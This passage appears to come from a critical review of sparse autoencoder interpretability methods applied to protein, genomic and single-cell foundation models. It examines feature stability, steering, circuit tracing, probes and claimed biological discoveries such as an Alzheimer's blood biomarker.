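To measure stability, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and count how many features have a close match in another run, usually defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Estimates for language models vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports unique matches for 1.1 to 3.9% of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller group recurred in almost none.

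The SAE's settings account for some of this variation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. This comparison changes the data and not just the seed,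 but it is another case where good reconstruction is weak evidence about individual features.

These results suggest that some biological SAEs are more stable than others. Simon and Zou used an L1 penalty and about a billion amino acids, both of which should improve stability. Kendiukhov's TopK SAEs for Geneformer were trained on only a million distinct gene positions, a fifth of Ghosh and colleagues' smallest sample, although their dictionaries were also much smaller. Parsan and colleagues' SAEs for the smallest ESM-2 allowed more active features per dimension than any language-model experiment above whose dimensions are known.

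No published study appears to have compared individual features across seeds in a protein, genomic or single-cell model. Schuster retrained an SAE on the single-cell model multiDGD with different seeds and found similar numbers of active features and similar proportions of feature types, but two SAEs could match on both measures without sharing any features.

The closest biomedical result comes from a small model of patients' clinical records. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) found that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds, and it advises against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

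An unstable feature may still be meaningful. Suppose one SAE uses four perpendicular directions and another uses four equal mixtures of them, with different combinations of plus and minus signs. The two sets span the same space, but every cosine between them is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space but divided it differently.

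In the same experiments, removing a set of stable features damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments.

For protein models, this makes broad claims safer than narrow ones. If a new SAE divided the kinase domain at different points, it would still find kinase features in ESM-2, but perhaps not one for the helix and strand just before the catalytic loop. Rare, unlabelled features are the most likely to be unstable, and they are also where researchers hope to find new biology. Retraining the SAE a few times before starting a laboratory experiment would be a simple precaution. A quicker screen may also be possible, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*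 describes six statistics from a single run that distinguish stable features from unstable ones fairly well (0.87, where guessing would score 0.5).

A feature can also be unreliable within a single SAE. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features in GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For rare features, the probability of staying active fell from 0.65 with k = 32 to 0.50 with k = 128, although reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. In a TopK SAE, a feature just above the cutoff can drop below it after a tiny change in the input, and a larger k leaves more features close to the cutoff.

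Many codons can change without changing the protein, and related proteins often do the same job with different amino acids. These variants are like paraphrases of a sentence, so a feature for a protein's function should stay active across them. Testing this doesn't require annotations of individual positions.

### Different dictionary sizes

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the trade-off behind feature splitting. An SAE with fewer features than there are concepts must miss or merge some concepts, while one with more features than concepts has dead or duplicate features.

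The evidence closest to biology comes from a transformer trained on molecules. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a larger dictionary contained very close matches (cosine above 0.9) for more than 80% of a smaller dictionary's features in early layers. In other layers, the two dictionaries were broadly similar, but fewer features matched one to one. Feature splitting would produce this pattern, but the study does not establish whether it is the cause. The early-layer result is encouraging, but features in those layers often depend on simple properties of the input, which any dictionary should find.

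A count of matching features also gives every feature the same weight. In hundreds of language-model SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were less interpretable than others and more often redundant. An SAE could therefore have thousands of well-labelled features while the features that account for most of the reconstruction remain hard to interpret.

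Counting matched concepts at several dictionary sizes would be more informative. If a dictionary eight times as large had eight times as many matched features but covered the same concepts, the extra features would be subdivisions of those concepts. Biohub's public SAEs for ESMC cover a wide range of sizes, so researchers could run this comparison without training new ones.

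## Whether the features cause the model's behaviour: ablation, steering and circuits

A feature can pass all of these controls and still have no influence on what the model predicts. For example, a Geneformer feature may be active on genes for copying DNA, and an enrichment test can show that it correlates with this process. If Geneformer also uses the feature, changing its value should change the predicted genes. A much stronger claim is that the biology works the same way, so that switching off those genes in a living cell would have the effect seen in the model. Establishing a biological cause requires experiments on molecules or cells, because experiments inside a model can only show that it uses the feature.

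### How to change one feature

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, and steering raises it or fixes it at a chosen value. Both follow the same steps:

1. Run the model up to the SAE's layer and record the activation x.
2. Encode x into features z, decode them into the reconstruction x̂, and keep the reconstruction error e = x − x̂.
3. Replace the chosen feature's value z_f with a new value α, which is 0 for ablation.
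4. Decode the edited features, add e back, and put the result in place of x.
5. Run the remaining layers and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

Because the decoder is linear, the edited activation is

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. The edit moves the activation along that direction and changes nothing else. Without e, the model would also lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. In layer 11 of Geneformer that is 18% of the variance, which could easily matter more than one of the 32 active features.

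An edit can also put the model in a state that never occurs on real data. If a feature never exceeds 5 on real data and a researcher sets it to 20, the later layers receive input unlike anything in training, and a changed output may only mean that the model has broken down. Ablation has a similar risk, because removing one of several features that always occur together creates an unnatural combination. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe steering as "controlled damage". Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping feature values within the range seen on real data. They can also push the activations equally far in a random direction to measure how much any disturbance of that size changes the output.

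Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature on a given input, while steering tests whether the feature is enough to produce an effect. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, ablating a feature may not change the model's output because a similar feature supplies the same information.

### Steering protein models

In language models, researchers often fix a feature at a high value on every token. Protein features are rarely active along a whole sequence, so Simon and Zou changed features at a single amino acid and looked for effects elsewhere. They chose three features that mark glycines in collagen-like repeats, where every third amino acid is glycine. The test sequence was methionine, glycine, two prolines, a masked position and two more prolines. They raised the features only on the glycine, added back the reconstruction error, and measured the model's predicted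 probability of glycine at each position.

The probability rose at the masked position, three places after the glycine. In further tests the effect continued over several repeats and grew weaker with distance. Three other features, chosen because they respond most specifically to glycine, affected only the position where Simon and Zou raised them. This comparison makes it likely that ESM-2 uses the periodic features to predict a repeat. But the experiment covers one very simple pattern, which Simon and Zou chose because success is easy to measure. Ablating the same features in natural collagen would show whether ESM-2 also depends on them.

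Steering towards a better protein requires a way to judge the result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) first trains a linear probe on SAE features to predict fitness, which is how well a protein variant performs in a laboratory assay. The researchers then multiplied the activations of the features with the largest probe weights and had ESM-2 produce a new sequence. They allowed at most five mutations per design, partly to keep the scores reliable, since for most proteins the scores came from a neural network trained on the assay data. For one bacterial protein, the assay covered every combination of amino acids at four positions, so they could look up each design's measured fitness. This is the better test, because a predictor's mistakes can't inflate the score.

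*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* applies steering to enzymes. It selects candidate features related to enzyme activity, tests them by intervention, and then fixes the values of the key ones or ablates them while the model generates sequences. This increased the enzymes' predicted activity, which is evidence that the features influence which sequences the model generates. Only laboratory measurements could show that the enzymes work better.

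The study also compares a protein language model before and after three rounds of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly. It looks for stretches where the two versions assign very different probabilities to the amino acids, and identifies the residues most closely associated with higher predicted binding strength (affinity). Because these probabilities are model outputs, the comparison shows what the training changed but not which features are responsible. If ablating a feature in the later version removed the new preferences, that would link the feature to the change.

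### A circuit for predicting contacts

A circuit is a set of features and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues looked for a circuit in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 that performs contact prediction, which means identifying the amino acids that touch in the folded protein. Their paper, *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, used the SAEs that Adams and colleagues had trained.

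In one experiment, researchers masked most of a protein but left visible two segments that touch each other and some of the sequence beside them. ESM-2 missed nearly all the contacts between the segments when slightly too little of the sequence was visible. Revealing two more amino acids in the bacterial enzyme MetXA raised the share of contacts recovered from 0.02 to 0.58, and revealing four more in TOP2, an enzyme that untangles DNA, raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

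Nainani and colleagues then used activation patching. They ran ESM-2 on the input with more visible sequence, replaced one feature's value at one position with its value from the input with less visible sequence, and measured how much contact recovery fell. Both values come from real runs on nearly identical inputs, which avoids the extreme values that steering can produce. They ranked all feature-position pairs by this effect and looked for the smallest set that could keep 70% of the original score when every other pair took its value from the input with less visible sequence. The set had 2,401 pairs for MetXA and 1,801 for TOP2, or 0.022% and 0.015% of all pairs.

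These percentages make the circuits look smaller than they are. A TopK SAE leaves almost all of its features at zero at any position, and a pair that is zero on both inputs can't belong to a circuit. It would be more informative to give each circuit's size as a percentage of the pairs whose values differ between the two inputs.

The reconstruction error is a bigger problem. At layer 8 alone, Nainani and colleagues gave every feature its value from the worse input but left the error unchanged. TOP2 still scored 0.59, more than two thirds of its original 0.86, so most of the information needed to predict the contacts must have been in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain. With only the error left unchanged, MetXA scored 0.03 at layer 4, 0.26 at layer 8 and 0.16 at layer 12, so the features matter more for that protein.

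In both proteins, important features in layer 4 respond to short motifs, and those in later layers respond to domains. One layer-4 feature is active two positions before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it switched on only when that isoleucine became visible. A layer-12 feature responds to the alpha/beta hydrolase fold, which MetXA has. For MetXA, ablating the motif or domain features in a layer removed between 35% and 47% of the score to be explained by that layer's features.

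Most of the domain features' effect came from features for domains that MetXA isn't annotated with. At layer 8, these features accounted for 38%, compared with 9.5% for those for the matching domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 cross-checks related folds. The labels could also be too narrow, since several of these domains have similar arrangements of helices and strands. On a large sample of proteins, 18 of the 23 proposed domain labels scored at least 0.95 at distinguishing proteins with the domain from those without it, where guessing would score 0.5.

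To test whether the motif features control the domain features, the team set a motif feature to its value from the worse input and recorded how a later domain feature changed. Then, in a fresh run, they made only that change to the domain feature and measured the loss of contacts. Several motif features affected the hydrolase feature in this way. But in MetXA, only 28 of the 316 strongest connections link two features the team could label, so much of the circuit remains unexplained.

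This is causal evidence that ESM-2 predicts some contacts by recognising a protein family. The model's method can therefore be far from the biological cause, since real proteins fold through physical forces. The evidence comes from two proteins with most of their sequence hidden, and ESM-2 may rely on other information when it receives the whole protein.

### Genomic models and a comparison with language models

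The Evo 2 team found steering harder than it is in language models. Part of the difficulty may be judging success, because evaluating a steered DNA sequence requires software or a laboratory, whereas anyone can see whether a steered text is about baseball. Evo 2 also generates one nucleotide at a time, so a feature for a whole gene would have to influence hundreds of nucleotides consistently. Ablation is easier to evaluate, and in experiments on two smaller genomic models, Ali found transcription factor features whose removal changed the models' predictions.

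Wrong labels can make steering look worse than it is. The 2025 paper AxBench, which introduced a test of steering in language models, concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the test on the language model Gemma 2 with different labels. They matched features to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. In several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. Asking for the topic in the prompt still worked better.

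Their matching score was a modified F1 that penalises false positives heavily. For a tag on 5% of posts, one false positive counts about 53 times as much as one missed post. Simon and Zou's F1 penalises false positives much less. Features that pass a stricter test might be better candidates for steering a protein model.

Besides using new labels, Jørgensen and Hansen improved the test by choosing the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the original test used one value for all. The features they selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old labels. A steering experiment in a biological model could therefore fail for at least three reasons besides the model not using the feature: a wrong label, an unsuitable strength or a poor choice of feature.

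### Ablating features in single-cell models

In the atlas, Kendiukhov ablated 50 richly annotated features at layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, in 200 cells each. Kendiukhov judged each ablation by its specificity, which is the size of the average change in the model's output at genes that match the feature's annotation, divided by the same quantity for all other genes. The median specificity was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features exceeded 2.

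Even a feature that Geneformer never used for anything specific could score above 1. Ablation changes the activation only at genes where the feature is active, and the annotation comes from the genes where it is most active, so most of the direct change falls on the annotated genes.

Averaging adds to the problem. The formula averages positive and negative changes before taking their size, so random changes cancel more completely in a larger group. If a cell had 100 annotated genes and 1,900 others, and the changes were pure noise, the ratio would typically be

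√(1,900 / 100) ≈ 4.4

The highest specificity, 114.5, came from a change of −0.208 at the annotated genes and +0.002 at the rest. Dividing by a number so close to zero can make almost any effect look specific. Kendiukhov's description of the method also doesn't mention adding the reconstruction error back. Pushing the activations by the same amount in a random direction, at the same genes, would show how much of the 2.36 is due to the feature.

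The same test on scGPT gave a median of 0.98, and no feature exceeded 2. But the original expression values were no longer available, so Kendiukhov gave every gene the value 1. No real cell expresses every gene equally, so the result is weak evidence of how scGPT uses its features.

### The single-cell circuit graph

Kendiukhov then traced how ablating one feature affects features in later layers, this time keeping the reconstruction error. The study ablated 30 features, chosen for their rich annotations, in each of several layers and ran 200 cells for each. Two features are connected by an edge if the later one changes in the same direction in more than 70% of cells and the absolute value of the effect size d is above 0.5. The effect size is the average change divided by a standard deviation, apparently that of the changes themselves. A tiny change can therefore have a large d if it is nearly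 the same in every cell.

| Model and input cells | Cells used to train the SAEs | Edges | Later feature fell | Edges sharing a term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, K562 | K562 | 52,116 | 80.1% | 52.9% |
| Geneformer, K562 | K562 and three tissues | 8,298 | 79.9% | 68.8% |
| Geneformer, three tissues | K562 and three tissues | 5,098 | 89.4% | 68.5% |
| scGPT, three tissues | three tissues | 31,380 | 65.5% | 53.0% |

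The four rows total 96,892 edges. This sum depends on how the edges were filtered, because Kendiukhov's counts for separate source layers add up to 164,872 for the first row alone.

Kendiukhov calls an edge inhibitory if removing the earlier feature lowers the later one, and reports "inhibitory dominance" of 65 to 89%. This reverses the usual meaning. If deleting one gene makes another less active, geneticists conclude that the first activates the second. So 65 to 89% of the edges are supportive, which agrees with Kendiukhov's explanation that later features depend on information in earlier ones.

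Many of the supportive edges may not involve much computation. The residual stream carries an earlier feature's direction forward, so any later feature whose encoder overlaps with that direction will lose some activation when the earlier feature is ablated. Some of the suppressive edges could come from the SAE instead of the model. The TopK SAE keeps exactly 32 features active, so when one drops out, another takes its place. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) argues that transcoders are better suited to tracing circuits because they approximate the MLP.

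The share of edges whose two features have an annotation in common is hard to interpret without a chance rate. Kendiukhov considers 53% far above chance because there are thousands of possible terms, but gives no figure for chance. The ablated features were chosen for having many terms, and some edges share more than 140. Suppose an earlier feature has 150 terms and a later one has eight, about the average for labelled features in the atlas. If all T possible terms were equally common, the probability of at least one shared term would be

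1 − (1 − 150/T)⁸

The estimated rate is 22% for 5,000 terms and 46% for 2,000. The real rate could be higher or lower, because some terms are much more common than others and related terms tend to occur together.

The table also suggests that this percentage depends strongly on the databases and the SAEs. Changing the input cells barely affected it, while changing the SAE's training data raised it by 16 points. Kendiukhov suggests that the figures for Geneformer and scGPT are similar because they reflect how biological knowledge is organised, and a chance rate would measure nearly the same thing. A researcher could find that rate by replacing each later feature with another from the same layer that has the same number of terms, then counting the matches again.

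Chance fully explains another apparent confirmation. Kendiukhov found that the features affected by ablation overlap by 91 to 95% with those that tend to be active together with features from an earlier layer, and says this validates both methods. But nearly every active feature is in the second group, so any set of active features would overlap with it about as much.

| Layers | Affected features that also show co-activation | All active features that show co-activation |
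|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 90.6% | 89.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 11 to 17 | 91.7% | 91.8% |

The direction of the edges is also uninformative. The method measures effects only in later layers, so every edge has to run from an earlier layer to a later one. From the fact that all 300 edges between DNA repair and the cell cycle run this way, Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's layers follow the biological order of events. A fairer test would compare the number of edges from repair to the cell cycle with the number in the opposite direction, after ablating equally many repair and cell-cycle features.

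Geneformer and scGPT share 1,142 pairs of connected biological processes, 10.6 times as many as when Kendiukhov shuffled the labels as a control. Some of this agreement could still come from choosing richly annotated features in both models, since the same well-studied processes would tend to appear as sources. Shuffling only the labels of the later features would control for this effect.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports a circuit for the part of ESMFold that builds protein structures, with known biochemistry supporting about 73% of its edges. That figure should be compared with the share of edges expected to have such support by chance. The study connects features using integrated gradients, which estimate one feature's influence on another from the model's gradients, so ablating the features would be a useful check on those estimates.

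The biological claim had the least support in the single-cell graph. For gene pairs derived from the graph's edges, the predicted direction of change in the CRISPRi screen was right 56.4% of the time, and predicted and measured effect sizes were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The directional accuracy may be no better than chance. For example, if 80% of the predictions and 60% of the measured changes were decreases, predictions unrelated to the measurements would be right 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the time.

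### Hubs and combined ablations

Tracing only annotated features could miss the most influential ones. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) therefore ablated all 4,065 features that were active often enough at layer 5 of Geneformer, using 20 cells for each and measuring the effects in three later layers. This produced 1,393,850 edges, an average of 343 per feature, though 72 features had more than 1,000.

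Eight of the 20 features with the most edges (the hubs) had no annotation. That is 40%, slightly below the 46.2% of all features that lack one. We would expect about nine in any group of 20, so the hubs are no less likely to be annotated than other features, although Kendiukhov calls the result a striking contrast with the overall annotation rate of 53.8%. Still, a study limited to annotated features would have missed these eight. A hub may also simply be a feature that is active on many genes, which Kendiukhov could check by comparing features that are active equally often.

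The study also ablated groups of three features and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum averaged 0.59 for three features from the same pathway and about 0.75 for pairs. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are highly redundant, and that redundancy increases as more features are removed.

The effect size could produce these ratios without any redundancy. Suppose each ablation changes a later feature by an average of μ with a standard deviation of σ, and the changes are independent and simply add up. Removing three features gives an average change of 3μ but a standard deviation of only √3 σ, so the ratio is

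(3μ / √3σ) / (3μ / σ) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

For two features it is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Both are very close to the reported values. Three features from different pathways gave 0.56, although they should be less redundant than features from the same pathway. Comparing the average changes directly, without dividing by the standard deviation, would settle the question.

### Steering cells

The same study steered 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. It multiplied each feature's activation by up to five in immature cells and tested whether the model's output became more like that for mature cells. All three features in the last layer pushed every cell towards maturity, while most features in earlier layers pushed most cells away from it. Kendiukhov regards this as causal evidence that a feature's layer determines the direction of the change.

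Three features are too few to support that conclusion. No later layers process an edit to a last-layer feature, so the edit changes the output in nearly the same way in every cell and tends to move all cells towards maturity or all cells away from it. If both directions were equally likely, all three features would push towards maturity one time in eight. The shifts were also tiny, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale based on cosine similarity.

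*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports more recognisable changes in AIDO.Cell. Raising and lowering an antiviral defence feature changed the predicted gene expression in opposite directions, and the steered cells matched the expected biological programs. The researchers also searched for a combination of features that would move CD4+ T cells, which mainly coordinate immune responses, towards CD8+ T cells, which kill infected cells. Some movement in that direction was likely because they chose the combination to produce it. The features make biological sense, but they describe a change in the model's activations and don't identify which genes someone would have to switch on or off to convert a real cell.

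## Whether the features help to predict and discover biology

A feature can change a model's output and still be of no use to a biologist. To be useful, features must either predict something researchers have measured or lead to a fact nobody had recorded.

### What a probe on features can gain

To test prediction, researchers usually train a linear probe, which multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight and adds up the results. The natural comparison is between a probe on an SAE's features and one on the raw activations. Because the SAE's decoder is linear, any probe with weights w on the reconstruction x̂ = D z + c is also a probe on the features z:

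w · x̂ = (Dᵀw) · z + w · c

Given enough data, a probe on the features can therefore lose only the information in the reconstruction error. It can also gain accuracy because the encoder is not linear. Suppose the activation's value along a motif's direction is 10 at the motif and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at a protein's other 99 positions. Researchers usually average over all positions to predict a property of the whole protein. In the raw average, the motif contributes 0.1, but the noise typically contributes as much (√99 / 100 ≈ 0.1). A feature with a threshold of 5 removes the noise, so its average is 0.1 with the motif and 0 without it.

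This advantage comes from the threshold and can arise even if the features aren't the model's own concepts. An SAE with a frozen encoder would be a useful extra baseline, but the comparisons below don't include one.

Adams and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on ESM-2 by predicting four properties: the local structure at each amino acid, a protein's location in the cell, its melting temperature, and whether the hamster ovary cells that companies use to make protein drugs can produce it. The probes did about equally well, except on local structure, where those using SAE features did better in most layers. The team did not include a sequence-similarity baseline, such as copying the answer from the most similar training protein. But they kept close relatives of the training proteins out of the test sets, which makes it less likely that the probes succeeded by matching test proteins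 to similar training proteins.

The main benefit of the SAE probes was that they were easier to interpret. For proteins in the nucleus, a highly weighted feature marked two clusters of lysine and arginine separated by a linker of variable length, a known signal for import into the nucleus. For helices, the top feature in an early layer just detected proline, which often occurs at the ends of helices. This helps explain why early layers predict structure poorly. For melting temperature, the top features in a middle layer each responded to a single amino acid, so the probe relied largely on amino-acid composition. Comparing the probe with a regression on the 20 amino-acid frequencies would show how much ESM-2 adds.

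A feature with a large weight may not cause the outcome it predicts. The feature that best predicted failure in hamster cells activates on a binding site for ATP, the cell's energy carrier. Adams and colleagues suggest that proteins with this site may disrupt the host's metabolism. Nobody has tested this, and the feature could equally mark a protein family that the cells produce poorly for another reason.

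### Predicting from few measurements

Sparse features might help more when measurements are scarce, because a probe could rely on a few relevant inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* tested this on six assays of five proteins. For each assay, the team fine-tuned the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on natural relatives of the protein and trained an SAE with 4,096 features. They then trained probes on 8 to 384 measured variants. The table below averages the six assays' published correlations between predicted and measured fitness for randomly chosen test variants.

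| Measured variants | SAE features | Raw activations | ESM-2's output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

With 24 variants, the SAE features have a small advantage over raw activations, but it almost disappears with 384. Two thirds of the advantage at 24 variants comes from one protein, green fluorescent protein, on which the output scores did better than both the features and the activations.

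The team reports that SAE features outperformed both alternatives in 67% of these random tests. In the published figures, which are given to two decimals, they were strictly best in 13 of 24 cases and tied for best in three, so they reach 67% only if ties count as wins. The share was 58% across all five kinds of test and 69% in two harder kinds, which used variants with mutations at new positions or with more mutations than the training variants. The SAE didn't help when ESM-2 itself predicted badly. The comparison also lacks a regression on the mutations themselves, which would need no protein model.

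Fine-tuning can make such results harder to interpret. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, the researchers trained an SAE on a model that had been fine-tuned on measured melting temperatures, so the features that predict temperature partly reflect those measurements.

### Predicting what an enzyme does

Hu and colleagues tested ESMC's features on 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 subclasses, which group enzymes by the reaction they speed up. They trained probes on 80% of the enzymes and tested them on the other 974. One baseline used the three-letter fragments in each sequence. The other used BLASTp, a standard search for similar sequences, to assign each enzyme to the subclass of its closest match.

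| Method | Right subclass | Right subclass in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter fragments | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| The 64 strongest SAE features, on or off | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE features' average activations | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Both sets of SAE inputs | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| Raw ESMC activations | not reported | not reported |

When BLASTp found a match, it chose the right subclass about 92% of the time. It found no match for 123 test enzymes, which the study counts as BLASTp errors. For these enzymes, the on-or-off features put the right subclass in the top five 62.1% of the time. Using BLASTp where it found a match and these features elsewhere would give a top-five accuracy of about 90.5%, the same as the best SAE probe. The features are therefore most useful for enzymes with no close relative in the training set.

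Hu and colleagues write that sparse representations can match or exceed dense ones, but without the last row of the table there is no evidence that the SAE contributed anything beyond ESMC. They also report accuracy for test enzymes grouped by similarity to the training set. Weighted by group size, those accuracies average about 70%, which is inconsistent with the 88.5% reported for all test enzymes.

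In a harder test, one whole subclass was left out at a time, and the task was to predict which of the seven main classes each enzyme belonged to. SAE features improved on three-letter fragments, with 47.7% of predictions correct compared with 26.6%. The test had no BLASTp baseline, which might also have done well, because the nearest enzyme from another subclass may often belong to the same main class.

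Individual features are interpretable, but each predicts little on its own. The feature most informative about hydrolases, enzymes that split molecules using water, has a description that matches their catalytic machinery. However, its mutual information with that class is only 0.025, out of a maximum of about 0.53, so it removes about 5% of the uncertainty about whether a protein is a hydrolase. The prediction depends on many features together, so an explanation based on the top few would leave out most of the evidence.

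For Evo 2, *LAMBDA* did include a raw baseline, and it beat the single prophage feature.

### Why discovery is a stricter test

When the labels are known, researchers can search thousands of features for the best match. They can't do this when they use a feature to propose a new discovery, because they don't yet know the answer. The proposal can also fail when tested in the laboratory.

The number of confirmed predictions means little without a base rate. If researchers use a feature to choose 100 candidate binding sites, they might confirm ten of them. The feature is useful if only 1% of equally conserved positions would have passed the same test, but not if 10% would have.

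A model called popEVE, which doesn't use an SAE, provides an example of tested discoveries. The Broad Institute's *New AI model could speed rare disease diagnosis* reports that popEVE linked 123 new genes to developmental disorders in a group of about 30,000 undiagnosed patients. Other laboratories have since independently confirmed 25 of them, and the remaining 98 may still be correct.

### Missing annotations

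Simon and Zou looked for database gaps by checking where a feature that otherwise matches a label well was active but the label was absent. Besides the missing Nudix box label, they found a protein with no label for peptidase S1, the domain in trypsin, although a feature for that domain was active over a stretch of about 80 amino acids.

Simon and Zou checked both cases against existing records. InterPro lists the expected motif or domain in each protein, but this confirms only that it is present somewhere in the protein, not that the feature marks the right position. The binding sites they proposed in sugar-transferring enzymes are plausible but untested, so they have even less support. In one enzyme, the labelled binding sites lie next to the positions where a feature is active, and Simon and Zou suggested that unlabelled enzymes have binding sites at the corresponding positions.

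Simon and Zou conclude that false positives often reveal missing annotations, but a few examples can't establish how often. Researchers could count the apparent false positives of every well-matched feature and report what share InterPro confirms, next to the share that a sequence search finds. A better test would be to choose and score the features using only the labels in a database release from several years ago, record the proposed additions, and check how many of them curators have since made. The protein model may have trained on newer sequences, but the labels added since that release would still be new.

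Hu and colleagues listed 169,859 possible enzymes among uncharacterised proteins by searching for words such as "hydrolase" in the names of domains that a database had already assigned to the proteins. They did not use SAE features to select these candidates, though the features could later help to rank them. Nobody has tested the list in the laboratory.

### Explaining genetic variants

The Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), which Goodfire developed with the Mayo Clinic, uses Evo 2 to predict whether and how a genetic variant causes disease. As Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes, it relies on supervised probes instead of an SAE:

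1. One probe predicts whether the variant causes disease.
2. Other probes predict known annotations, such as splice sites and protein domains, for the DNA with and without the variant.
3. The differences between the two sets of predictions form a profile of what the variant may disrupt.
4. A language model turns this profile, with information about the gene, into a written explanation.

The disease probe gave a disease-causing variant a higher score than a harmless one 99.7% of the time, across 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a database of variants and their reported effects. This figure combines easy and hard comparisons, since a new stop codon is much more likely to cause disease than a change that leaves the protein the same. Goodfire reports better results than existing tools within the different types of variant, which is stronger evidence. The probe also transferred to laboratory measurements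 of mutations in four genes, but it has not yet been tested on the roughly two million ClinVar variants whose effects are uncertain.

The evidence for the explanations is much weaker. A language model graded explanations of 154 well-documented variants and gave them an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 when the explaining model had only basic information about the variant. These grades reflect plausibility, and a more detailed explanation may earn a higher grade without being correct. Giving the explaining model the profile of a different variant in the same gene would show how much the grades depend on having the right profile.

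Pearce and colleagues' published *EVEE* dataset (2026) contains about 4,900 probe outputs for each variant. The probes can find only mechanisms that someone has already annotated, so EVEE may apply known biology to a new variant but can't discover a new kind of mechanism. Goodfire suggests that SAEs could help discover new kinds.

### A biomarker for Alzheimer's disease

Of these projects, Goodfire's work with the biotechnology company Prima Mente has come closest to making a discovery with SAE features. Prima Mente's model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human DNA and the methyl groups attached to it, which affect how cells use their genes. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood.

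Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an SAE trained on the last layer of Pleiades. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

They then built a simple classifier that doesn't use Pleiades. They started from seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genome regions, or 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original group of 81 people. The table below shows how it did on 25 people from another study. The score is the probability that a person with Alzheimer's ranks above a person without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

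| Measurements used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types that released the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This finding was predicted before it was tested, and the test used people whose data had not been used to choose the measurements. The result is encouraging but very uncertain. The interval for fragment length only just excludes chance performance and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so a sample of 25 people is too small to show that length is the better marker.

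The biological explanation is also uncertain, because fragment length may reflect the disease or something else, such as how the samples were handled. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned a peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples could also score poorly on the Parkinson's data. Goodfire says that validation in larger groups is under way.

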